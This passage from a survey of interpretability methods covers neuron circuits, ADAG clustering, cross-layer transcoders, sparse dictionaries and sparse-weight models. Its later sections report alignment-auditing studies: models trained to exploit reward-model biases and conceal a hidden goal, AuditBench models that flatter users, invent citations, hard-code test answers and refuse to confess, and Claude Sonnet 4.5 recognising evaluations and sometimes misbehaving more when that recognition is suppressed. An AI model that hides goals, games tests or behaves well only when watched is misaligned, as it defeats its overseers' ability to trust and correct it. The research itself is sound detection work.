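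x · ∂a/∂x = s · (g · u + u · g) = 2a

With s = 1, g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 6, but the credit assigned to the parts of the input adds up to 12. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient. Without it, the credit would double at every MLP block, so a path through ten blocks would receive 1,024 times the correct amount.

These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons. The researchers measured faithfulness and completeness by removing units from the original model, so a bad approximation could make RelP pick the wrong neurons but couldn't inflate the circuit's scores. However, because the attention weights are fixed, the circuit can show that information about one word reached another position in the text, but not why the attention block moved it there.

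RelP's advantage is less clear outside this setting. Arora and colleagues also tried it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. RelP scored 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two kinds of integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best-performing method, but an older method that uses a single ordinary gradient also scored 0.08.

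### Results on subject–verb agreement

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 458,752 neurons at every token. RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features because it helped the SAEs much less. It slightly improved the circuits of features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs and did not improve those from SAEs trained on the residual stream.

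Outside a benchmark, researchers often have no partner sentence to compare with, so the team repeated the test without partners, measuring each activation from zero. Neurons again needed considerably smaller circuits than the other units. The result also held when the researchers removed units by setting them to zero instead of their average.

The appendix repeats the paired test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. Circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries. Neurons did a little less well against SAE features than on Llama, and the paper describes them as competitive with the features, or approaching them. For the 2B model, the researchers tried dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and dictionary size made no significant difference to the circuits.

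A circuit also has connections, called edges. To find them, the team started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much each directly influenced the later ones, excluding influence that passes through other MLP blocks. Circuits with about 100,000 edges exceeded 80% faithfulness. A person may be able to go through a list of 200 neurons, but there are far more connections explaining how those neurons work together.

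These results support a claim about circuit size on an easy task. The sentences follow fixed patterns in which only grammatical number varies, and a circuit scores well if it distinguishes two verb forms. A behaviour that draws on more knowledge may involve many more neurons, and the benchmark can't show whether SAE features would then have an advantage.

The choice of dictionaries also limits the comparison. Transluce used a single family of SAEs for each model, although *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAE designs differ greatly in how well they recover known concepts. Transluce did not test transcoders or CLTs, which Anthropic uses for its own circuits. Its paper does criticise Anthropic's comparison of CLTs with neurons for selecting the neurons by activation strength instead of attribution.

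A circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons could still be much harder to understand than one of 200 dictionary features with one meaning each. The researchers examined this in a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". They found that neurons in the middle layers represent the noun's number (singular or plural) at "secretaries", and neurons in the last layers represent the verb's number at "cars", just before the verb.

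But the researchers had to read the text examples that activated the neurons most strongly to see this, because Transluce's automatic descriptions were often too vague. The catalogue describes neuron 4,140 in layer 17 as responding to "words indicating qualities or categories", while the researchers concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another neuron's label mentions references to objects or concepts, but the neuron seems to respond to plural subjects.

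### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To show that such circuits can reveal steps of reasoning, Arora and colleagues used a question that Anthropic researchers had already studied with CLTs: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, a model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of this form, each about a different city.

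The Dallas question has no wrong verb to compare with, so the researchers traced contributions to the sum of the model's five highest logits. They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of this sum, which left 257 neurons. They then selected by hand 23 of these whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six clusters: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3).

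The neurons don't always fit their cluster names neatly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. The description of one neuron in the "say Austin" cluster is about words ending in "un".

The researchers then steered each cluster, multiplying the activations of its neurons by a number α:

v → α · v(x)

Setting α to 0 switches the neurons off, 2 doubles their activations and a negative value reverses their sign. For every cluster except "state", Transluce found a value between −4 and 4 that changed the model's most likely answer. Because Transluce chose α separately for each cluster, how the answer changed is better evidence than the fact that it changed. With the "Texas" cluster suppressed, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

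One neuron in the "say a capital" cluster, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, was important for the whole set of questions. Its description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron alone switched the most likely answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in a majority of the 50 examples. This suggests that the model identifies the state as a separate step and that the neuron helps it get from the state to the capital.

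The six clusters correspond to the categories that Anthropic's researchers had found in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues call this match striking, since they used a different model and a different unit of description. The match is good evidence that the two-step reasoning is real and not an artefact of training a dictionary. It is weaker evidence that someone who didn't expect the reasoning would have found it by studying neurons, because Arora and colleagues knew Anthropic's categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by their labels. The steering results depend less on this knowledge, although they cover only the chosen neurons.

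The team also excluded 12 neurons from its circuits by hand. These neurons were active for every dataset and at many positions, so they seemed unrelated to any specific task. Seven of them appear in another of the paper's experiments, in which the model infers a user's gender from what the user writes, and they have six of the eight highest attribution scores listed for the answer "non-binary". Excluding such neurons makes a circuit easier to read but also omits units on which the output depends heavily. The exclusion applies to the case studies, where the main evidence is steering, and doesn't explain the faithfulness scores on subject–verb agreement.

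### Neurons whose labels hide what they do

In another case study, the model added two numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 problems. Anthropic had found CLT features that track the last digit of the answer. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that do the same by checking how well each neuron's attribution score separates sums with a given last digit from all others. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC above 0.9 or below 0.1. (A value near 0 is just as informative as one near 1, with the sign reversed.)

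When a search covers this many neurons, some will fit almost any pattern by chance, so the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which shouldn't matter in decimal arithmetic, the AUROC stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. They did find one neuron that distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and one related to divisibility by 5.

The descriptions of these neurons give almost no hint of their role. The best neuron for sums ending in 1, with an AUROC of 0.999, has a description about the word "and" before lists. A neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about years in texts on US presidents. The examples in that description are years ending in 7, but a reader would hardly guess that the neuron helps with addition. The team would have missed both neurons if it had picked them by their descriptions, as it did for Dallas.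 The researchers found them because they already knew which property to look for and could label every problem by that property.

In a test with antonyms in nine languages, the team found neurons for the language of the prompt, for the given word (such as "hot") and for the scale it belongs to (such as temperature). No single neuron represented the idea of an opposite. Here too, the researchers had chosen in advance which properties to search for.

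### Automating the interpretation with ADAG

Arora and colleagues name circuit size as their main limitation. A circuit of 257 neurons for a nine-word question is small relative to the model but too large for a person to interpret easily. Circuits built from dictionary features have the same problem. Birardi and Paulo report in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that circuits of CLT features contain thousands of units even for short prompts. Tan, Kabir and colleagues estimate in *Circuit Oracle* that experts need hours to get from a graph of transcoder features to an insight that matters for safety.

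In April 2026, Transluce released ADAG, a system that automatically sorts a circuit's neurons into clusters and describes them. The researchers had done both steps by hand for the Dallas example.

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG because a neuron's exemplars and the tokens it directly promotes don't fully show its role. Both kinds of evidence concern the position at which the neuron is active, but the neuron may depend on much earlier words and affect much later ones. The team sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured where their activations came from. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position more than half the time.

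ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile for every prompt. One half of the profile shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation a, and the other half shows how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer:

input attribution of token i = x_i · ∂a/∂x_i

output contribution to answer j = a · ∂(logit of j)/∂a

To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions, p, and of their output contributions, q. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

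S = 2pq / (p + q)

It then averages S over the prompts in which both neurons belong to the circuit. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with p = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, q is negative and counts as zero, so S is zero. This matters for steering because the effects of two such neurons would partly cancel if they were in the same cluster.

A standard clustering algorithm then groups the neurons. With 64 clusters for the state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10% of pairs for k-means, a simpler method. But the clusters aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart, was only 0.19. A person also has to choose the number of clusters, and the team used between 20 and 256, depending on the task.

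In the last step, language models write and score two descriptions of each cluster, one of its inputs and one of its outputs, and another model condenses them into a short label. The team tested this step on eight clusters that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas question. A human expert and the automatic system each described the clusters, and a simulator predicted the attribution profiles from their descriptions. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and real profiles.

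| | Human expert | ADAG |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Descriptions of outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

As in Transluce's earlier comparison with a human expert, the system could choose the best of many attempts (20 here), and the simulator may favour descriptions written by a language model. The result shows that ADAG's labels are good enough to replace the expert's on these eight clusters, but it does not show that they are correct in a deeper sense.

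### What ADAG's clusters do

For the Dallas question, the unmodified model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The next table shows what happened when the researchers switched off three of ADAG's clusters.

| Cluster switched off | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, with 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
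| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The "not" in the last label means that the cluster suppresses these answers, so it makes sense that removing the cluster raises the probability of "Austin". Arora and colleagues conclude that ADAG reproduces their earlier finding without human intervention.

The paper's complete results are more mixed. Of the 25 clusters in the Dallas circuit, only the first in the table changes the top answer when removed. For a city in Georgia, the model tends to answer "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Switching off a cluster labelled "state name bias" puts "Atlanta" ahead, which fits the label and shows how a circuit might help locate the source of an error.

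Other labels are less dependable. Cluster 36 is called "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's lists and "state tokens" in another. The team also ran ADAG on Qwen3 32B, a larger model, and found a cleaner circuit there than in Llama. One cluster in that circuit is labelled "Sacramento S-capitals". Removing it lowers the probability of "Austin" in answer to the Dallas question from nearly 100% to 1%, so the cluster must be involved with capitals in general, and the researchers themselves describe it as a broad capitals cluster. Someone who had only the label would probably have ignored this cluster.

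Addition was harder to control. The researchers traced all 10,000 problems, which took about six hours on four graphics processors, and looked closely at 18 + 24. The circuit contained clusters such as "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". Neither switching off nor doubling any single cluster changed the top answer, 42. Switching off the second of these clusters did make 41 and 43 somewhat more likely, as expected if it favours even numbers. The result fits earlier findings that Llama adds by combining many rough rules, none of which is decisive. Steering one cluster at a time is a poor test of such a mechanism because the other rules can compensate.

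The team's most practical test used a prompt that led the unmodified Llama model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. Steering single clusters could reduce that share to zero or raise it to about 90%. Two of the clusters also predicted which of 150 variants of the prompt would be most likely to produce harmful advice, with correlations of about 0.7 in either direction. This is closer to the downstream tasks the DeepMind team had asked for, but the researchers didn't compare ADAG with simpler ways of finding which parts of a prompt matter. One of the clusters that reduced harmful answers to zero also seems to be responsible for following instructions in general, so switching it off would not be much use as a safeguard.

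*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* proposes a simpler way to form clusters, in which a language model groups neurons or dictionary features by reading their existing descriptions. It reports that these clusters are as interpretable as those made by people. The method found a cluster for the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of 100 questions about state capitals. Because it relies on existing descriptions, it should work well where these are informative, as with places and capitals, but would probably fail on the addition neurons, whose descriptions mention lists and presidents. ADAG's profiles come from the task itself, so it can group such neurons together even when their catalogue descriptions are wrong.

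## Laboratories that kept building sparse dictionaries

Several laboratories kept training sparse dictionaries after March 2025, for different purposes. Anthropic uses them to work out how its Claude models reach an answer and to check models for problems before release. Google DeepMind trained a large collection for outside researchers. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside a model that became harmful after further training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built dictionaries for software developers and scientists. A dictionary that works for one of these purposes may be of little use for another.

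### How Anthropic replaces the MLP blocks

The influence of one SAE feature on another in a later layer is hard to trace because it passes through MLP blocks. Each MLP neuron responds to its combined inputs, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues used this approach to build a "replacement model", in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) substitute for the original neurons.

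For each layer ℓ, the CLT computes

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_k W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, where k runs over all layers up to ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream vector, a^ℓ is the list of feature activations and ŷ^ℓ is the prediction of the MLP block's output y^ℓ. JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

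where W_dec,i^ℓ combines everything that feature i writes to any layer, and the researchers choose λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Once a feature is clearly active, a still higher activation costs almost nothing extra, so this penalty is closer to a count of active features than the sum in a basic SAE.

Besides the CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the team trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model. When the researchers replaced all the small model's MLP blocks with the largest CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of the prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

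The 50% figure applies only to the small model. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token. The largest CLT for the small model had an error of 11.5% with 88 active features. Small errors can add up to a wrong prediction because each layer of the replacement model receives activations that earlier layers have already distorted, and the CLT was not trained on such activations.

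### Error nodes and attribution graphs

A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the researchers build a "local" replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at the original model's values, as RelP does, and add the missing part of each MLP output, y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, as a fixed error term. These corrections guarantee that the local model produces exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

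With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's influence on a later feature is linear until the later feature's threshold. The researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from node s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of all direct connections between the two on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input. If three edges contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 4, and the feature is active if its threshold is lower than that.

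Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they show how much of a feature's input the cross-layer transcoder failed to explain, but not where that part came from.

A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If N is the resulting table of weights, the total influence of each node on each other node is

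B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the input to the answer, this path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the answer typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. A researcher then reads the remaining features, groups similar ones by hand and draws a simplified diagram.

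One example uses a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, whose acronym the small model completes correctly after the letter N. The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to the answer "DAG". "National" has little influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the model's attention patterns, which the graph doesn't cover.

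Two measurements on example prompts show why Anthropic prefers CLTs to a separate transcoder for each layer. With a CLT of 10 million features, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error nodes. With separate transcoders of the same total size, only 37% traced back to the tokens. Paths through the graph were also shorter with the CLT, averaging 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. However, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, training can produce short paths that the original model doesn't use.

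Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. When they removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates of influence ranked the effects fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72). When they made the same changes in both models, the results were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable as a source of hypotheses about single steps than as a complete account of a long computation.

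### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku with the CLT of 30 million features. They studied the two-step Dallas question, which Transluce later repeated with neurons, and how the model writes rhymes. In one couplet, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although a model that produces one word at a time could have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

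To check this, the researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green". This changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word.

In another case, a user gave Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which it can't calculate, and suggested an answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate result that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the reasoning that the model wrote out before its answer changed to match. This is close to what Marks had in mind when he said that interpretability is most valuable for overseeing reasoning. However, the researchers had a clear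 guess about what they would find, which someone auditing a new model wouldn't have.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they try, though they say the rate is difficult to quantify. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases the diagrams cover a small part of what the model does.

Some of the failures come from attention. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this. But the graph takes the model's attention to that word as given, so it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model located it. The graph has the same gap when a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question. Transluce's circuits also have this limitation.

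Other failures come from the dictionary. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user scrambled the spelling and capitals in a request for password-stealing software. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin. The CLT is least accurate on unusual text, which includes many attempts to get round a model's safeguards. DeepMind's team had seen a similar problem when it ran its probe on reconstructed activations from unfamiliar data.

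### The auditing game of March 2025

Anthropic also tested whether SAEs help people find a problem they don't already know about. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it.

The goal involved reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about a study that had found biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on some of these biases and not to reveal why. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, for instance by ending its poems with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just the specific behaviors it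 was trained on.

Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Successful teams used SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. Because the teams differed in members as well as access, one game isn't enough to determine how much any single tool contributed.

The biases were easy to find in the training data because it contained documents that described them outright. Semantic search, which matches passages by meaning, could find those documents without a dictionary or even the model's activations, so it is a strong baseline for the SAE.

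Later in 2025, Anthropic repeated the game with AI agents, which can be restarted any number of times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

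Semantic search would be less useful if a model had learned a goal from rewards in training, because there might be no document to find. A dictionary could still contain a feature related to the goal. The game doesn't test this case, although it is probably the more worrying one.

Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model with a CLT of 10 million features. They trained it on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on chat conversations. One of its features was active almost exclusively on text about the biases or the invented study. But when the researchers formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations, the feature was active on all of them, compared with one when they left out the formatting. The researchers conclude that the biases had become part of the character the model plays as an assistant.

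They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

- For the extra verse in a poem, the probability fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a question about law schools, the model had added advice to call the emergency services in 42% of its responses and advice to vote in 56%. These shares fell to 6% and 0%.
- When the user asked for a one-word soup ingredient, the answer changed from "chocolate" to "vegetables". Here most of the influence ran through other features, which suggests that training had also taught the model a direct habit of recommending chocolate.

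This is good evidence that a CLT can show how a hidden goal affects particular answers. It is weaker evidence that the CLT would have revealed the goal, because the researchers knew about the biases when they searched for features.

### Dictionary features in Anthropic's model assessments

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on the model's internals, which discusses evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

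The news site Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that researchers found features that responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. These features seemed to represent that the situation was artificial. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests influences some of the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

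This use of features requires much less of a dictionary than a complete account of the model would. The dictionary can miss many concepts, as long as it contains some features for the concept being studied and suppressing them has the expected effect. Questioning the model alone cannot provide the same information, because the model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output.

Another Anthropic system card lists two more uses for sparse dictionaries. The first is model diffing, where researchers compare models without choosing in advance what to look for. This depends on the dictionary containing features that reveal differences they didn't expect. The second is targeted feature monitoring, where researchers track features they have already chosen. Linear probes are a more direct alternative for this second use.

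SAEs were still in use in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for examining Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used gradients to find the features that mattered most for a given output. Feature labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An SAE on one layer takes far less compute to train than a CLT and can show which concepts were active while the model did something suspicious, but it can't trace a computation from step to step.

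These assessments now also use methods other than dictionaries. The Sonnet 4.5 card covers probes for evaluation awareness. It also covers logit diff amplification, which makes rare behaviours more common by exaggerating the difference between two model versions' scores for the next token. Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4 used an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel. Neither logit diff amplification nor the agent needs a dictionary.

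### SAEs against newer auditing tools

SAEs did poorly in a larger comparison of such tools, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They taught the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess.

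An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The SAE tool used a dictionary that Goodfire had published for the original Llama model. It ran the target model on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token and kept only the positions where these features had a common theme. The agent then read the features' labels. The tool helped little with any type of model.

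The best tools didn't use the model's internals. In one, a second language model wrote the beginnings of many texts, and the target model continued them as plain documents instead of answering as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Among the tools that read or changed activations, the most useful were a form of steering and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language, so the researcher gets a description without first choosing a dictionary.

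The SAE clearly helped in one case, which involved models that were sceptical of AI regulation when a user discussed particular laws. One version had been trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The agent found this version's behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. However, it succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that had no access to the model's internals.

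Sometimes the SAE supplied good evidence that the agent failed to use. One behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents also failed to use good evidence from other tools, and they expect this problem to shrink as agents improve.

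The result therefore reflects the combined performance of a dictionary, a method of filtering it and an agent. Goodfire published its SAEs in January 2025, before the modified models existed, so they could not have learned features specific to the hidden behaviours. An SAE trained on the model under investigation, as in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos, might do better. The comparison also included no neuron-based tool, so it doesn't show that Transluce's approach works better than dictionaries.

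### Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind's team released its largest set of dictionaries nine months after deprioritising fundamental SAE research. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement published on 19 December, describes the set as, to the team's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to date. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total.

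The dictionaries cover Gemma 3, a family of open models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version and a chat version.

| Type of dictionary | Coverage |
|---|---|
| SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Every layer of all ten models |
| Transcoders | Every layer of all ten models |
| Wider range of dictionary sizes, up to about 1 million features | Four layers of each model |
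| Crosscoders, which describe several layers with one set of features | The same four layers together |
| CLTs | All layers of the 270-million and 1-billion models |

CLTs are missing for the larger models, probably because they take so much compute. Each CLT feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and every later one, and each pair of layers needs its own set of decoder weights. The 1-billion model, with 26 layers, needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 sets, and the largest model, with 62, would need 1,953. To reduce the compute needed, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2*, technical report, 2025) started their multi-layer dictionaries from features that single-layer ones had already learned, skipping those that closely resembled one they had chosen in an earlier layer.

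Several training choices address faults that the team had found in its earlier work. To reach a chosen sparsity L*, the researchers used the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active features. An ordinary sparsity penalty always rewards having fewer active features. This one has its minimum at the target, so with a target of 50 it treats 40 and 60 active features as equally bad. A second penalty falls on features that are active very often, an idea the team had tried in its March 2025 post. In its stronger form, it removed every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

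To reduce absorption, the team also used a version of Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations both alone and together with the rest. For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the base models' dictionaries on conversations that included the chat model's own replies, which were missing from the first Gemma Scope's training data.

The transcoders come with an optional shortcut from input to output:

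ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip can reproduce the roughly linear part of what an MLP block does, so features don't have to. This improved reconstruction at the same sparsity. It also made attribution graphs smaller, although McDougall and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt. They found, as Anthropic had, that cross-layer transcoders produce smaller graphs than separate transcoders for each layer.

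The report measures reconstruction, sparsity and how well language models can predict a feature's activity from its label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has since cast doubt on such measures, and McDougall and colleagues themselves note that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable metric for an SAE's quality. They don't report a new version of the harmful-intent test, but their list of open problems for others includes finding practical tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines.

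Google DeepMind made this large release despite the decision of March 2025. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by its interpretability team, mentions that decision and says the team still hopes the dictionaries will be a useful tool for the community. In the technical report, the researchers say they are interested in tracing large circuits and in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour, but are less excited about fundamental research into new SAE designs.

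The two positions are compatible if we treat the release as infrastructure for other researchers. Most academic groups can't afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, but they can use DeepMind's at little cost. The scale of the release is harder to reconcile with the team's earlier doubts about large training costs. The release shows that the laboratory considers public dictionaries worth a great deal of computation, but it isn't new evidence that they outperform simpler methods.

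### OpenAI's misalignment features and weight-sparse models

OpenAI used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give malicious advice about other subjects. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared SAE feature activity before and after such training, then steered with the features that had changed to see which affected the model's behaviour.

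The most influential feature was one they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Its activity also helped predict whether a model would be misaligned. In ordinary text, the feature responded to the words of morally dubious characters, which suggests that the narrow training led the model to take on a kind of character it had learned from its original training data.

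The researchers wanted to explain a change in a model, not to give a full account of the model. Difference-in-means, applied to activations from before and after the training, might give a direction that steers the model just as well, but without a description. The SAE feature was active on passages of ordinary text, and the researchers got the idea of a persona from those passages.

In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The researchers trained new models in which almost all weights are zero, so that each neuron is connected to only a few others, rather than training a dictionary for a finished model. The method makes connections sparse, unlike an SAE, which makes activations sparse. A model with so few connections has less scope to spread a concept over many neurons, and its own neurons can serve as readable units. Anthropic's team had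 given up in 2023 on training models with readable neurons, after its attempts failed.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit contained neurons that detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double, and an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) that carries this information to the end of the text.

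Sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Making them larger improves the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also present early results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which would be necessary to explain the models people use.

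A circuit found by removing parts can also be readable without being faithful to the complete model. The search looks for any small set of parts that performs the task, and the complete model may perform it differently. A neuron can even take on a role that it didn't have before the other parts were removed. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the circuit is faithful. Researchers would also need to check that the neurons have the predicted effects in the complete model, and that the circuit makes the same mistakes as the complete model on unfamiliar examples.

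### Goodfire

Goodfire's early work relied heavily on SAEs. In January 2025 it released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. It also offered developers a service for inspecting and steering such models through their SAE features. In the *AxBench* tests, however, prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAE features did.

SAEs have a clearer purpose in Goodfire's work with scientists. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, trained an SAE on Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences. Some of the features corresponded to known biological structures, such as the boundaries between a gene's protein-coding and non-coding parts. Prompting helps little here because Evo 2 can't follow instructions in ordinary language. The aim is also to find out what the model has learned about biology, including things biologists haven't yet named. Rediscovering known structures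 makes it more plausible that other features are meaningful, but each new one still needs a biological test.

By mid-2025, Goodfire was also investing in an alternative to dictionaries of activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey split a model's weight matrices into simple components:

W ≈ W_1 + W_2 + … + W_n

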